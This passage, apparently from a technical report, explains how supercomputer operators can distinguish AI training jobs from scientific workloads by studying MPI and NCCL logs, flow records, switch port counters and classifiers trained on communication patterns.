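The decline in data sent per iteration can be hard to see in a port counter, however, because the iterations also get shorter. Halfway through the factorization, the remaining matrix has half as many rows and half as many columns, so each iteration sends half as much panel data, but the update takes a quarter of the time. If each rank performs 50 trillion operations per second, the update time falls from 0.18 to 0.044 seconds, and panel traffic per rank rises from about 3 to about 6 gigabytes per second. To find the decline, an analyst has to measure individual messages or separate the iterations.

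The partner count also reflects the process grid. Kamil and colleagues measured 30 partners on 256 processors for SuperLU, which factorizes matrices consisting mostly of zeros. That matches a 16 × 16 grid, where a rank has 15 others in its row and 15 in its column. They note that this count grows with the square root of the number of processors, as it would in a square grid.

### Matrix multiplication and eigenvalue solvers

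Large matrix multiplications often use the same kind of process grid. In each step, some ranks broadcast a strip of one matrix along the rows of the grid, and others broadcast a strip of the other matrix along the columns. The strips stay the same size, so the volume of traffic is constant from step to step, as in training.

Traffic in row and column groups can also come from training, because a job that combines tensor and data parallelism has two such sets of groups. The balance of traffic between the two sets usually differs, though. In a simulation on a square grid with square matrices, row and column traffic are about equal. In the 70-billion-parameter training example, each GPU sent more than 40 times as much for tensor parallelism as for data parallelism, and the tensor traffic stayed inside the servers.

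Eigenvalue solvers look more like training. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. In materials science, the eigenvalues are the energies that electrons can have. *Advancing the distributed Multi-GPU ChASE library through algorithm optimization and NCCL library* (Wu and Di Napoli, 2023) describes a solver that repeatedly multiplies a large matrix by a set of trial vectors until they settle on the eigenvectors.

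To keep the trial vectors distinct and extract the eigenvalues, the ranks need to sum square matrices with one row and one column per trial vector. Wu and Di Napoli write that materials problems rarely exceed a few tens of thousands of rows, and that users typically want about 10 percent of the eigenvalues. For 30,000 rows and 3,000 trial vectors, the array to be summed is

3,000 × 3,000 × 16 bytes = 144 MB.

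That is nearly six times the size of PyTorch's default gradient bucket. The solver also uses NCCL, the same library as most AI training. Wu and Di Napoli replaced MPI with NCCL for the collectives, which avoids copying data between GPU and CPU memory, and ran the solver on up to 3,600 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A log of such a job could contain large NCCL all-reduces on thousands of GPUs and no halo exchange. The fluid simulation in IB-Flows and the molecular dynamics program with a neural network force model also use NCCL, so using NCCL does not prove that a job is training.

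The solver's traffic still contains two clues. First, each multiplication produces partial results that the ranks add up, alternately within the columns and within the rows of the grid. Second, the solver sets aside eigenvectors once they are accurate enough, so some of the arrays it sums shrink as the calculation proceeds.

### Two years of jobs on Mira

These examples do not show how common large collectives are in everyday scientific computing. *Characterization of MPI Usage on a Production Supercomputer* (Chunduri, Parker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed jobs on Mira, an Argonne machine with 786,432 processor cores and no GPUs. The tool Autoperf intercepted MPI calls and recorded how often a job used each function, how long the calls took and how many bytes they handled.

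They wanted to study real scientific work, so they left out jobs outside two US programs that award computing time to major projects. They also left out programs that had used less than 0.1 percent of the machine's total core-hours. Most of the remaining jobs had no Autoperf log:

| Jobs in 2016 and 2017 | Number | Core-hours | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 682,255 | 11.6 billion | 1,450 |
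| From the two major programs | 505,648 | 11.1 billion | 819 |
| After removing little-used software | 405,100 | 10.6 billion | 110 |
| With an Autoperf log | 86,490 | 2.6 billion | 64 |

Jobs lacked a log if they crashed, used another measurement tool or never made MPI's closing call. Some particle-physics codes, including MILC, bypassed MPI and used the machine's own communication interface. MILC relies heavily on neighbor exchange, so its absence from the logs probably makes collectives look more dominant than they were.

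About 34 percent of the core-hours went to MPI calls, and collectives accounted for 66 percent of that time. All-reduce alone took 19.4 percent, followed by broadcasts at 14.0 percent and barriers, in which ranks only wait for each other, at 13.2 percent. Almost half of the jobs used no point-to-point messages. Only five of the 64 programs spent most of their communication time on them, and Chunduri and colleagues describe such programs as neighbor-exchange codes.

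MPI time is a poor guide to traffic, however, because Autoperf includes time spent waiting for slower ranks. An 8-byte all-reduce can therefore take up much of a job's time while sending almost no data.

The most heavily used operation was the small all-reduce, of at most 256 bytes. The paper estimates that about 40 percent of jobs used reductions this small, while Chunduri and colleagues' conference slides give 60 percent. On Cetus, a smaller machine used to develop and test the same kinds of programs, the share was about 85 percent.

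Nearly 20 percent of the jobs on Mira used all-reduces of 512 kilobytes or more, which surprised Chunduri and colleagues. A rule that treated every large all-reduce as a sign of training would flag many of these jobs. But 512 kilobytes is far below the 25 megabytes of a default gradient bucket, and the paper does not show how many jobs came close to that size.

The sizes are also averages, because Autoperf recorded only the total bytes and the number of calls. A job with one 100-megabyte all-reduce and a million 8-byte ones would average 108 bytes and count as a user of small messages. The 20 percent may therefore leave out jobs that made large all-reduces only occasionally.

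### Who made the large all-reduces

Chunduri and colleagues do not name the programs. They are unlikely to be AI training, since machine learning is not among the fields listed, though several programs are listed only as "other".

Quantum chemistry is a more plausible source of large all-reduces. Many of its methods describe a molecule by a matrix with one row and one column per basis function, a building block for the shape of the electron cloud. If every rank computes some of the contributions to the matrix and needs the whole matrix for the next round, the ranks have to sum their contributions with an all-reduce. With 8-byte numbers, 256 basis functions give a matrix of 512 kibibytes, and 1,000 give one of 8 megabytes. Eigenvalue solvers like Wu and Di Napoli's are another candidate. So are plasma codes in which several ranks track different particles in the same region and then add up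 the electric charge on a shared grid.

One program that a few users ran thousands of times could have produced most of the 20 percent. Three of the 64 programs, including the quantum chemistry code GAMESS, accounted for about 31 percent of the logged jobs but only 7 percent of the core-hours. The share could also be quite different elsewhere. *A Large-Scale Study of MPI Usage in Open-Source HPC Applications* (2019) criticizes earlier surveys for relying on small samples or on the jobs of particular computing centers.

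### Jobs with almost no communication

About 20 percent of the logged jobs on Mira spent almost no time in MPI. Chunduri and colleagues attribute this to Monte Carlo programs such as QMCPACK and QWalk, which estimate the properties of atoms and materials by random sampling. Each rank can draw its own samples for a long time, after which the ranks only need to combine a few averages. *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) extended the Autoperf data to 2019 and counted each program run separately, even when one job contained several. About 30 percent of the 377,968 logged runs spent little time in MPI, while about 40 percent spent more than half their time in it.

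Some kinds of training also leave the network quiet. A job might fit inside one NVLink domain, or a user might train hundreds of small models separately, one per GPU, to compare settings. DiLoCo is quiet most of the time, but its synchronizations, at 24 gigabytes per learner in the earlier example, are far larger than the averages a Monte Carlo program sends.

### Features that still separate them

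For each kind of job, the table lists the most similar kind of training, the features that can separate the two, and a case where those features fail.

| Scientific job | Similar training | Separating features | When they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transforms | Expert parallelism | Size: equal blocks in every step. Groups: no separate groups that sum gradients | The experts have an even load, and gradients stay on NVLink |
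| LU factorization | Tensor and data parallelism combined | Trend: each iteration sends less than the one before | The analyst has only average data rates |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor and data parallelism combined | Groups: similar volumes along rows and columns | The process grid is far from square, and its rows fit inside servers |
| Eigenvalue solver | Data parallelism with large all-reduces | Groups: sums alternate between rows and columns. Trend: some arrays shrink | The log does not record which ranks take part |
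| Summing a matrix in quantum chemistry | Plain data parallelism | Period: the sums stop once the result settles, often after some tens of rounds | The program repeats the calculation for thousands of atomic positions |
| Monte Carlo sampling | DiLoCo, or training inside one server | Size: only small exchanges | The training never uses the network |

Features that depend on time require a long enough record. The LU example runs for about a minute, but its volume per iteration falls by only 3 percent in the first five seconds. An analyst who saw only those five seconds could easily mistake it for a job with constant traffic.

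## What communication logs, flow records and switch counters show

An analyst can record a job's traffic at several points, from the program's own calls to the ports of a switch. Records made inside the program contain the most detail but usually require the user's cooperation. The operator can collect switch data without the user's help, but it is less detailed.

| Instrument | Where it runs | What it records | Who has to cooperate |
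|---|---|---|---|
| MPI profiler | Inside the program | Type of call, size, count and duration, sometimes the partner | The user, or a center that adds the profiler to every program |
| NCCL log or plugin | Inside the NCCL library | Type of collective, size, group and time | Whoever sets up the job's software environment |
| Packet mirroring and flow records | Switches | Source, destination, size, start time and duration | The operator |
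| Port counters | Switches and network cards | Total bytes and packets since the last reading | The operator |

### MPI profilers

Each MPI function has a second name, so a tool can put its own version in front of the original, record the details of each call and pass the call on. *IPM*, a profiler from the US computing center NERSC, requires no changes to the source code; the user only adds it to the command that links the program. According to its homepage, IPM keeps a fixed-size table with entries for combinations of details such as call name, buffer size and partner.

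To build a communication matrix from such a table, an analyst multiplies each message size by its count and adds the result to the cell for that sender and receiver. If rank 3's table lists 640 sends of 87 kilobytes to rank 4, cell (3, 4) gets 55.7 megabytes. The analyst should use the sender's entries, because NERSC warns that IPM can overstate the size of received messages. IPM reads the size of the receiver's buffer, which may be larger than the message.

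Autoperf, the tool behind the Mira statistics, does not record which ranks exchange messages, so nobody can build a communication matrix from its logs. It also writes out data for only four ranks: rank 0 and the ranks with the highest, lowest and near-average MPI time. Its overhead is low enough to run it on every job. Chunduri and colleagues measured less than 0.2 microseconds of extra time per call for small messages, and less than 0.05 percent of run time in three programs on 256 servers.

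### One call, many messages

A profiler that intercepts calls cannot see which ranks exchange data during a collective. *Online Dynamic Monitoring of MPI Communications* (Bosilca, Foyer and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a reduce, which sums arrays like an all-reduce but gives the result to only one rank. When 64 ranks perform a reduce to rank 0, a call-level profiler records 64 calls that name rank 0 as the destination. Taken literally, these calls would put 63 entries in column 0 of the communication matrix. But with a binary tree algorithm, every rank except 0 sends its partial sum to a parent, so the true matrix has the same 63 entries and total bytes in a different arrangement, with at most two entries in any column.

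One monitor runs inside Open MPI, a widely used MPI library, below the point where the library breaks collectives into messages. It counts messages and bytes for each pair of ranks, sorts messages by size, and separates those the program sent directly from those a collective produced. Across 26 benchmark runs, it added about half a percent to the run time on average. The largest increase was 4.2 percent, in a run that lasted less than a tenth of a second.

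Bosilca and colleagues used the more accurate matrix to move ranks that exchange a lot of data closer together, which cut the time for a reduce of five million integers on 64 ranks from 470 milliseconds to 338.

Even this method works only if the library performs the reduction. According to libfabric's *fi_cxi* manual page, HPE's Slingshot network can accelerate small reductions in the network itself. Such a reduction, like SHARP's in-switch sums, need not produce any messages between pairs of ranks.

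### NCCL logs and plugins

NCCL logs its operations if the user sets an environment variable. Borzyk gives an example entry from a group of four GPUs. It records an all-reduce of 131,072 two-byte numbers, or 262,144 bytes, for which NCCL used the ring algorithm, eight channels and its fastest protocol for short messages.

An analyst can estimate the traffic from these details. In a ring of four ranks, each rank sends 2 × 3/4 of the payload, or 393,216 bytes. The protocol's flags double this to 786,432 bytes, three times the logged size. To build the matrix, the analyst adds this amount to four cells, one for each link in the ring. If a program builds an all-to-all from sends and receives, the log lists each send, and the analyst can enter them directly.

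Working out which ranks belong to a group is harder, because the log identifies each group by a memory address that differs between processes. Borzyk's software therefore treats groups with identical sequences of operations as the same group. This could merge groups that do the same work on different data, such as the tensor-parallel groups of two model copies.

The log can also overcount operations. In a run with four-way tensor parallelism, one rank logged 8,682 all-gathers, but its GPU executed only 4,341, the same number as each of the other GPUs. Borzyk could not determine why. The log records when a program queued an operation, not when the data moved, so Borzyk had to match it with a separate trace of GPU activity.

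Newer tools get timing from NCCL itself, through an interface for profiler plugins. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* presents a plugin that users can load by adding a few lines to their job script. A sample record shows an all-reduce of 17.2 gigabytes that took 62 milliseconds, along with the group's identifier and size, the rank and the number of servers. This group had eight ranks on one server, so the switches would normally record none of its traffic, even though the operation was larger than the gradient array of the 8-billion-parameter model. AMD's *Using the RCCL Inspector plugin* describes an equivalent for AMD's library. NVIDIA also has a version that can log individual network transactions.

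Plugins that record NCCL calls can miss some of them. In *Where Did My NCCL Calls Go?* (2026), Laso, Salimi Beni and colleagues compared three such plugins on the Leonardo supercomputer. In benchmarks on eight GPUs, NCCL Inspector recorded about two thirds of the collectives, Google's CoMMA recorded a quarter or less, and the team's own plugin, ncclsee, recorded all of them. All three plugins had negligible overhead.

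In a real training job on 16 GPUs, NCCL Inspector recorded every all-reduce but only 65 percent of the broadcasts and 31 percent of the all-gathers. CoMMA recorded 25 percent of the all-reduces, because it collects data from one process per server and each server had four. An analyst who compared the shares of different collectives could therefore mistake gaps in the recording for features of the job.

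### Mirrored packets and flow records

A switch can copy passing packets, or just the first part of each, to a separate server. Software there combines the copies into flow records, each describing one transfer. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses such records on a commercial platform whose customers rent GPUs without telling the operator how they use them. Each record gives the source and destination addresses, start time, duration, size and the switches along the route. It does not show whether the transfer was part of a collective, or which one.

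Mirroring needs no software on the customer's servers, but it produces a lot of data. A network card running at 50 gigabytes per second sends about 12 million 4,096-byte packets each second. Copying just the first 64 bytes of each would produce 0.8 gigabytes per second for every busy card. Flow records are much smaller because one record can summarize millions of packets.

An analyst can build a matrix by adding up the flow sizes for each pair of addresses. The rows stand for network cards or GPUs instead of ranks, so a halo exchange may not produce diagonal bands, but this doesn't change the number of partners. Lost packets, retransmissions and gaps in collection can distort the sizes.

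The records also mix all the jobs on the machine. To separate them, Jiang and colleagues put any two GPUs that exchange data into the same cluster, then merge clusters that cover exactly the same servers. The second step is necessary because traffic inside a server does not pass through the switches. In the earlier 128-GPU example, each GPU's network traffic goes only to GPUs in the same position in other servers. The first step would therefore produce eight clusters of 16 GPUs, each covering the same 16 servers. Merging them recovers the job, but the same rule would also merge two unrelated jobs that each used four GPUs in all 16 servers.

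### Port counters

A port counter is a running total for one port of a switch or network card. Subtracting one reading from the next gives the traffic between them. On InfiniBand, the standard counters cover bytes and packets in each direction, errors, and the time a port spent waiting to send. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its InfiniBand management software, UFM, collects about 30 main counters for bandwidth, congestion and errors, and about 120 in a slower, more detailed set.

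Slingshot, which many large US supercomputers use, has far more counters. Its network card can count 1,427 kinds of event, according to HPE's *CPE Cassini Performance Counters User Guide*. These include packets by size and by traffic class, and how long congestion stopped the card from sending. OVIS-HPC's *ldms sampler slingshot metrics* documents a plugin that operators can use to collect these counters from every card. The plugin is part of the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS), a monitoring system for large clusters.

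The size counters measure packets rather than messages, which limits their usefulness. A Slingshot packet usually holds at most 4,096 bytes of data. In the 512-cell simulation, a face message of 10.5 megabytes becomes 2,560 full packets, and an edge message of 20.5 kilobytes becomes five. A gradient bucket also becomes full packets, so the counters put all three in the same size category. They can separate these only from very small messages, such as the 40-byte corner messages or the numbers in a dot product. Large transfers also involve many small packets, because the receiving card answers requests with response packets. By default, the card counts these in a separate traffic class.

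A port counter does not record destinations, so it cannot fill in a communication matrix. If every rank has its own port, the counters give the total of each row (bytes sent) and each column (bytes received), but many different matrices have the same totals. If the four GPUs from the NCCL log were in separate servers, each port would count 786,432 bytes in each direction, apart from packet headers. The counts would be the same if each rank sent 262,144 bytes to each of the other three, as in an all-to-all, or 393,216 bytes to each of two neighbors, as in a simulation of a rod bent into a circle.

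Counters also don't record job names. Slides by the Network Based Computing Laboratory list this as a limitation of existing InfiniBand monitors, which do not exchange information with the job scheduler. If each server runs only one job at a time, an operator can match a server's port to a job using the schedule. This does not work for links between switches, which can carry traffic from many jobs at once.

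### Sixty-four hosts under eight leaf switches

Counters at several ports can still reveal something about destinations, because they show how much traffic leaves each leaf switch. Suppose a job has 64 ranks, one on each of 64 hosts (servers), and each host has one network card. Each of eight leaf switches connects eight hosts, with ranks 0 to 7 under the first leaf, 8 to 15 under the second, and so on. The analyst divides the total bytes a leaf sends to the spine switches by the total it receives from its hosts.

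In a ring all-reduce, each rank sends only to the next rank in the ring. Seven of the eight ranks under a leaf switch send to another rank under that leaf, so only one rank's traffic, 12.5 percent of what the eight send, leaves the switch. With the 16-gigabyte gradient array, the hosts would send 252 gigabytes into each leaf per step, and 31.5 gigabytes of that would go on to the spine.

For the halo exchange, suppose the ranks form a 4 × 4 × 4 grid with wraparound, numbered along x, then y, then z. The eight ranks under a leaf form two complete rows along x, so both x neighbors of each rank are under the same leaf. One y neighbor is too, but the other y neighbor and both z neighbors are under other leaves. Three of each rank's six equal messages, or 50 percent, therefore leave the leaf.

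In an all-to-all, each rank has 63 partners, seven of them under its own leaf. The other 56 receive 89 percent of the traffic.

These three values are far enough apart for simple byte counters to distinguish the jobs, but only if the analyst knows how the scheduler placed the ranks. The table compares this placement with two others. In rotation, rank 0 is under the first leaf switch, rank 1 is under the second, and so on, until rank 8 is under the first again.

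| Pattern | In rank order | In rotation | At random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 12.5% | 100% | 89% |
| Recursive doubling | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Halo exchange | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| All-to-all | 89% | 89% | 89% |

With random placement, a rank's partner is equally likely to be on any of the other 63 hosts, 56 of which are under a different leaf. The average share crossing between leaves is therefore 56/63, or 89 percent, for every pattern. A single random placement of the ring would typically be within about four percentage points of that average. Rotation moves the ring from the lowest share to the highest, above the all-to-all. When the ranks are in order, recursive doubling, another all-reduce method, has exactly the same share as the halo exchange.

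Real placements often fall in between, because a scheduler assigns whichever hosts are free. An operator who knows a job's hosts and rank order can calculate the expected share for each pattern. But if the placement is scattered, the expected shares are too similar to tell the patterns apart.

The share of traffic that crosses the spine also depends on the wiring. On a rail-optimized network like SAKURAONE's, GPUs in the same position on different servers can sum gradients within one pod without sending anything to the spine, so that share could be zero even for a job that all-reduces constantly.

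### Hidden and mixed traffic

The example assumes one rank per host. If the 64 ranks are GPUs in eight servers, the rank-order percentages apply to the traffic that leaves each server, and the network cards would carry only an eighth of the ring's bytes. If all eight servers were under one leaf, the links to the spine would carry none of the patterns' traffic. In a rack that connects 72 GPUs by NVLink, the entire exchange could bypass even the leaf switches.

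When jobs share a leaf switch, its counters combine their traffic. Suppose two jobs share the 64 hosts, each using four hosts under every leaf. One runs a ring in rank order, which sends 25 percent of its traffic out of each leaf, and the other runs an all-to-all, which sends 90 percent. If both send equal amounts, 58 percent of the combined traffic goes out of each leaf, which is closer to the halo exchange's share than to either job's. The counters at the hosts' ports would show how much each job sent, but not how much of it went to the spine.

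Groves, Gu and Wright (2017) measured this interference on Cori, a supercomputer with Cray's Aries network. In *Understanding Performance Variability on the Aries Dragonfly Network*, they timed all-reduces of 8 bytes to 8 kibibytes while other jobs were running. On 512 servers, message size explained 0.1 percent of the variation in the slowest process's time. Among the slowest 5 percent of operations, the highest count of incoming traffic at any part of a router explained 71 percent of the variation. They note that identical all-reduces should produce constant traffic counts on an otherwise empty network, so competing jobs are a likely source of the variation.

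Each Aries router has more than 1,000 counters, but ordinary users could read only those on routers assigned to their own jobs. An administrator had to set up any view of the whole network.

Adaptive routing also changes what the counters record. When congestion on a route reaches a threshold, Aries sends packets on a detour. In the network with eight leaf switches, a different route between leaves would move traffic from one spine link to another without changing the total that leaves each leaf. In Aries, where routers connect directly to one another, a detour can take packets through routers that serve neither the sender nor the receiver. Those routers also count the bytes, so adding up the traffic on all links overstates how much the job sent.

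Storage traffic can distort the totals even when no other job is running. Unlike SAKURAONE, some Slingshot machines use one network for both the jobs and the Lustre file system, as Flux Framework's *Slingshot Interconnect* indicates. Suppose the simulation on the 64 hosts uses 512-cell blocks and saves its full state every 100 steps to storage beyond the leaf switches. Over 100 steps, the hosts under one leaf send 50 gigabytes in halo exchanges, and half of that leaves the leaf. Saving the state adds 43 gigabytes, all of which leaves, so the share of traffic leaving the leaf rises from 50 to 73 percent.

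### Readings slower than a training step

Most monitoring systems read counters too rarely to show individual training steps. The table compares several documented intervals with the two-second step of the 8-billion-parameter example.

| Network and source of readings | Interval | Readings per step |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, UFM's stored history (default) | 5 minutes | One per 150 steps |
| InfiniBand, UFM Telemetry run separately (default) | 1 minute | One per 30 steps |
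| Slingshot, LDMS | 1 to 5 seconds | 0.4 to 2 |
| Ethernet, NVIDIA switches (default) | 5 milliseconds | 400 |
| NVIDIA network cards (example setting) | 100 microseconds | 20,000 |

The InfiniBand defaults come from NVIDIA manuals. For Slingshot, OVIS-HPC's *ldms sampler cxi sampler* describes readings every five seconds or faster as "relatively fast". An example in *ldms sampler slingshot info*, the manual for a related plugin, uses a one-second interval. Operators can shorten many of these intervals, so the values reflect common practice more than a physical limit.

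Reading a counter too infrequently can also produce a false cycle in the data. In *Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads*, Vogt, Yang and colleagues (2025) imitated training traffic on a programmable switch. One of their patterns sends 100 gigabits per second for two seconds, every nine seconds. If a monitor read the counter every 30 seconds, starting with a burst, the first interval would contain four bursts and the next two would contain three each. The average rates would be 26.7, 20 and 20 gigabits per second, repeating every 90 seconds, so an analyst would see a cycle ten times as long as the true one. With readings every five minutes, the rates would vary only between 22.0 and 22.7 gigabits per second, and the traffic would look almost constant.

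Hardware that samples more often can capture the bursts. NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* gives sampling intervals of 0.1 to 12.75 milliseconds for its Ethernet switches. At the default of 5 milliseconds, a switch would take 14 readings during the 0.07-second burst from the 8-billion-parameter example. NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Diag* describes a similar function in recent network cards, which store samples in their own memory until software collects them. Some cards can run that software on their own processor, so the operator could take readings without running a program on the user's server.

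Frequent readings make the leaf calculation harder, though, because the calculation compares different ports. If a monitor reads the spine links a tenth of a second after the host ports, one reading can include a whole burst that the other leaves out. This error hardly matters over five minutes, but at intervals of milliseconds the switches need closely synchronized clocks. NVIDIA recommends a protocol that keeps them accurate to about a microsecond.

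Reading counters more often also produces more data. Two 8-byte counters on each of 1,000 ports produce 4.6 megabytes per day when read every five minutes, and almost 14 terabytes when read every 100 microseconds.

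## Classifying programs from MPI communication logs

Around 2010, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Davis, began using IPM logs to work out which program a supercomputer had run. Job names are unreliable because users can rename a program or leave it with the compiler's default name, `a.out`. *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines* (Peisert, 2010) says a computing center might want to know whether a job resembles the user's usual jobs, the work the user applied to do, or something the center forbids.

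### Learning from ten runs

Peisert used ten runs to train the classifiers and ten to test them. Six of the twenty were runs of the fusion code GTC with different settings. Peisert trained the classifiers almost entirely on runs with 64 ranks, then tested them on runs with 256.

In the first experiment, each rank was a separate example with six features, such as its ratio of point-to-point to collective communication. The four learning methods mostly failed, and none recognized any rank of Cactus. In the second experiment, each run was one example, with twelve features that described ranks 0 and 1 or were averages over all ranks. Two of the methods identified eight of the nine runs whose code they had seen in training.

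Peisert suggests that rank 0 often coordinates the others and rank 1 resembles the rest, so the first experiment gave too much weight to nearly identical ranks. The rank number, one of the six features, may also have caused errors. The only 256-rank run in the training data was of MHD2D, a plasma code, so ranks 64 to 255 of any other program could match only MHD2D's ranks by number. With three of the four methods, most misclassified programs were labeled as MHD2D.

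The tenth test run used Hypre, an equation solver that was not in the training data. In the first experiment, the nearest-neighbor method, which copies the label of the most similar training example, labeled Hypre's ranks as GTC or MHD2D. This kind of classifier always picks one of the programs in its training data, so it would also label an AI training job as one of the scientific codes.

### Dwarfs

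The Berkeley and Davis researchers hoped to recognize the type of computation as well as the individual program. They used a list of types called dwarfs, each defined as "a pattern of communication and computation common across a set of applications". *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (Whalen, Engle and colleagues, 2012) traces the list to Phillip Colella, who named seven dwarfs in scientific computing: dense linear algebra, sparse linear algebra, spectral methods, n-body methods (particles that act on each other), structured grids, unstructured grids and Monte Carlo methods. Others later added six from outside scientific computing, such as graph traversal and dynamic programming.

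A program's dwarf largely determines which data each rank needs from other ranks. Cactus is a structured-grid code and exchanges halos, while PARATEC is a spectral code and performs all-to-alls. Two codes with the same dwarf should therefore communicate in similar ways, even if different people wrote them.

Neural network training is not a separate dwarf. Most of its arithmetic is dense linear algebra, but the traffic from summing gradients in data-parallel training has little in common with that of MADbench, a dense linear algebra code whose processors communicated with dozens of others.

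### Comparing runs as graphs

Whalen, Engle and colleagues collected 328 logs (34 gigabytes) from runs of 19 codes on 8 to 2,048 ranks. They turned each log into a graph, with a node for each rank and an arrow for each type of MPI call from one rank to another. They then tested whether a method could determine whether two graphs came from the same code. The true positive rate is the share of same-code pairs that the method matched, and the false positive rate is the share of different-code pairs that it matched.

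| Method | True positives | False positives | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph matching | 26.6% | 0.0% | 18 minutes |
| Three-node motifs, without call types | 56.9% | 8.3% | Hours |
| Four-node motifs, without call types | 77.6% | 2.2% | Days |
| Four-node motifs, collectives marked | 79.0% | 2.3% | Days |
| Call distributions | 92.3% | 0.5% | Under 2 minutes |

Subgraph matching checks whether the smaller graph occurs exactly within the larger one, regardless of how the ranks are numbered. It made no false matches but missed most of the true ones, because the same code can produce different graphs. In the molecular dynamics program NAMD, for example, which ranks communicate with each other depends on how the molecules are arranged. The method would also fail to match ring all-reduces of different sizes, since a ring of 64 ranks does not occur within a ring of 128.

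Motifs are small patterns of three or four connected nodes that occur more often than chance would predict. For each pattern, the software calculates

z = (count in the graph − average count in random graphs) / standard deviation in random graphs.

A statistical test then compares the motifs of two graphs. The comparison tolerates small differences between runs, but finding the motifs took so long that the team left out some graphs, especially those with 512 or more ranks.

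The third method counts how often each rank calls each MPI function, without using the graph. In an example from the paper, a rank in one run makes 15 sends, 20 receives and 5 barrier calls, and the same rank in another run makes 18, 19 and 4. The shares are 37.5, 50 and 12.5 percent in the first run and 43.9, 46.3 and 9.8 percent in the second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adds up the shares in a fixed order and finds the largest gap between the two running totals, here 6.4 percentage points. With about 40 calls per rank, a gap of this size could easily be chance, so the ranks count as a match. Two runs match if more than half of the ranks do, counting only rank numbers that exist in both.

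With the same shares but 2,000 calls per rank, the test would treat the gap as a real difference. The method therefore gets stricter as jobs get longer, and might reject a match between two long runs of the same program because their settings differ slightly.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false matches, because most pairs of logs come from different codes. If each of the 19 codes had contributed the same number of logs, there would be about 2,700 same-code pairs and 51,000 different-code pairs. Call distributions would produce about 2,500 correct matches and 250 false ones. Four-node motifs without call types would produce about 2,100 correct matches and 1,100 false ones, so more than a third of the matches would be wrong.

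### Without the names of the calls

The best method uses only the names of MPI functions and how often each rank called them, and an observer outside the program has neither. The motif results without call types come closest to what a network observer could do, since they depend only on which ranks exchange data. But the 77.6 percent is not a reliable estimate for network data, because the researchers built the motif graphs from logged calls, which do not include the messages that a ring or tree algorithm sends during a collective.

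A graph that ignores the amount of data can also be distorted by one brief all-to-all, which connects every pair of ranks even if each rank spends the rest of the job exchanging halos with six neighbors. Whalen and colleagues note that many programs perform an all-to-all at some point, which rules out simple methods based only on which ranks communicate with each other. A network observer could reduce this problem by weighting each connection by its bytes, as with the AMG2023 measurements.

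### Machine learning on 29 codes

Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, used a larger collection of 1,681 logs from 29 codes. They classified individual log entries rather than whole runs, trying to identify which code had produced each entry. A typical entry records that a rank called `MPI_Isend` 26 times to send 599,136 bytes to rank 1.

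They compared three models. Naive Bayes treats the features of a log entry as independent for a given program. Tree-augmented naive Bayes also lets each feature depend on one other feature. For example, message size can depend on the type of call. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

The scores are F1 values, which combine precision (the share of entries labeled as a code that really came from it) and recall (the share of a code's entries that the model labeled correctly):

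F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Code | Dwarf | Naive Bayes | Tree-augmented | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTC | Unstructured grids | 96.4% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| MADbench | Dense linear algebra | 88.8% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| MILC | Structured grids | 85.9% | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| VASP | Spectral methods | 70.2% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| PMEMD | n-body methods | 72.1% | 80.1% | 77.3% |
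| PARATEC | Spectral methods | 62.0% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Average of all 29 | | 80.7% | 88.1% | 88.3% |

The gap between the first two models shows that combinations of features contain useful information. In Cactus, for example, the messages that ranks repeated most often were also very small, and naive Bayes cannot use that connection.

Most errors involved codes with the same dwarf or the same library. PARATEC was the hardest code to recognize, with a recall of 63.1 percent. Of the PARATEC entries it missed, the classifier labeled only 11 percent as VASP, which also relies on Fourier transforms, and another 11 percent as two programs with similar linear algebra. The remaining 78 percent were spread over the other 25 codes.

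Whalen and colleagues expect a classifier to recognize dwarfs (broad classes of computation) much better than it recognizes individual codes, but they did not test this. Identifying the class would be enough to tell AI training from simulation, as long as training had a class of its own.

### Entries from the same run

The 88 percent figure is for single entries, but a computing center would want to classify whole jobs. Since a job has many entries, the center could label it with the code predicted most often among them. PARATEC might then be easy to identify, because 63 percent of its entries are matched to the right code and the errors are spread across several other codes. The paper does not report results for whole jobs.

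The test may also have been too easy, because entries from the same run could have been in both the training and test data. The researchers drew a sample of entries, 5 percent the size of the full data, with equal numbers from each code. They then used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other four. They say they kept the codes balanced across the parts, but do not mention keeping each run's entries together.

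If the researchers split the entries at random, nearly every run contributed to both training and testing. Suppose a simulation has equal blocks and each rank sends 599,136 bytes to each neighbor. A model trained on some of the run's entries could identify the rest by this unusual size, without having learned anything about the code in general. On another grid the messages would have a different size, so 599,136 bytes would no longer identify the code.

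Balancing the sample may have made the overlap worse. The software added entries for codes with little data, which normally means copying existing ones. Because it did this before the split, identical copies could have ended up in both the training and the test data.

A stricter test would leave out whole runs, or all runs with certain settings. Peisert's test on larger runs was closer to this, but ten test runs are too few for a reliable error rate.

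### Subtracting known patterns

*Automated Characterization of Parallel Application Communication Patterns* (Roth, Meredith and Vetter, 2015) presents AChax, a tool meant to describe how a program communicates rather than identify the program. AChax breaks a communication matrix down into patterns from a library. When a pattern fits, the tool subtracts as much of it as possible and searches the remainder for more patterns. It tries different sequences of patterns and picks the one that leaves the fewest bytes unexplained.

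Roth (2018), in *Scalable, Automated Characterization of Parallel Application Communication Behavior*, shows the search on an artificial matrix for 64 ranks. The best sequence explains 97 percent of the traffic:

| Pattern subtracted | Bytes per pair of ranks | Bytes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,938,568 |
| All-to-all | 1,024 | 2,809,800 |
| Broadcast from rank 0 | 4,096 | 2,551,752 |
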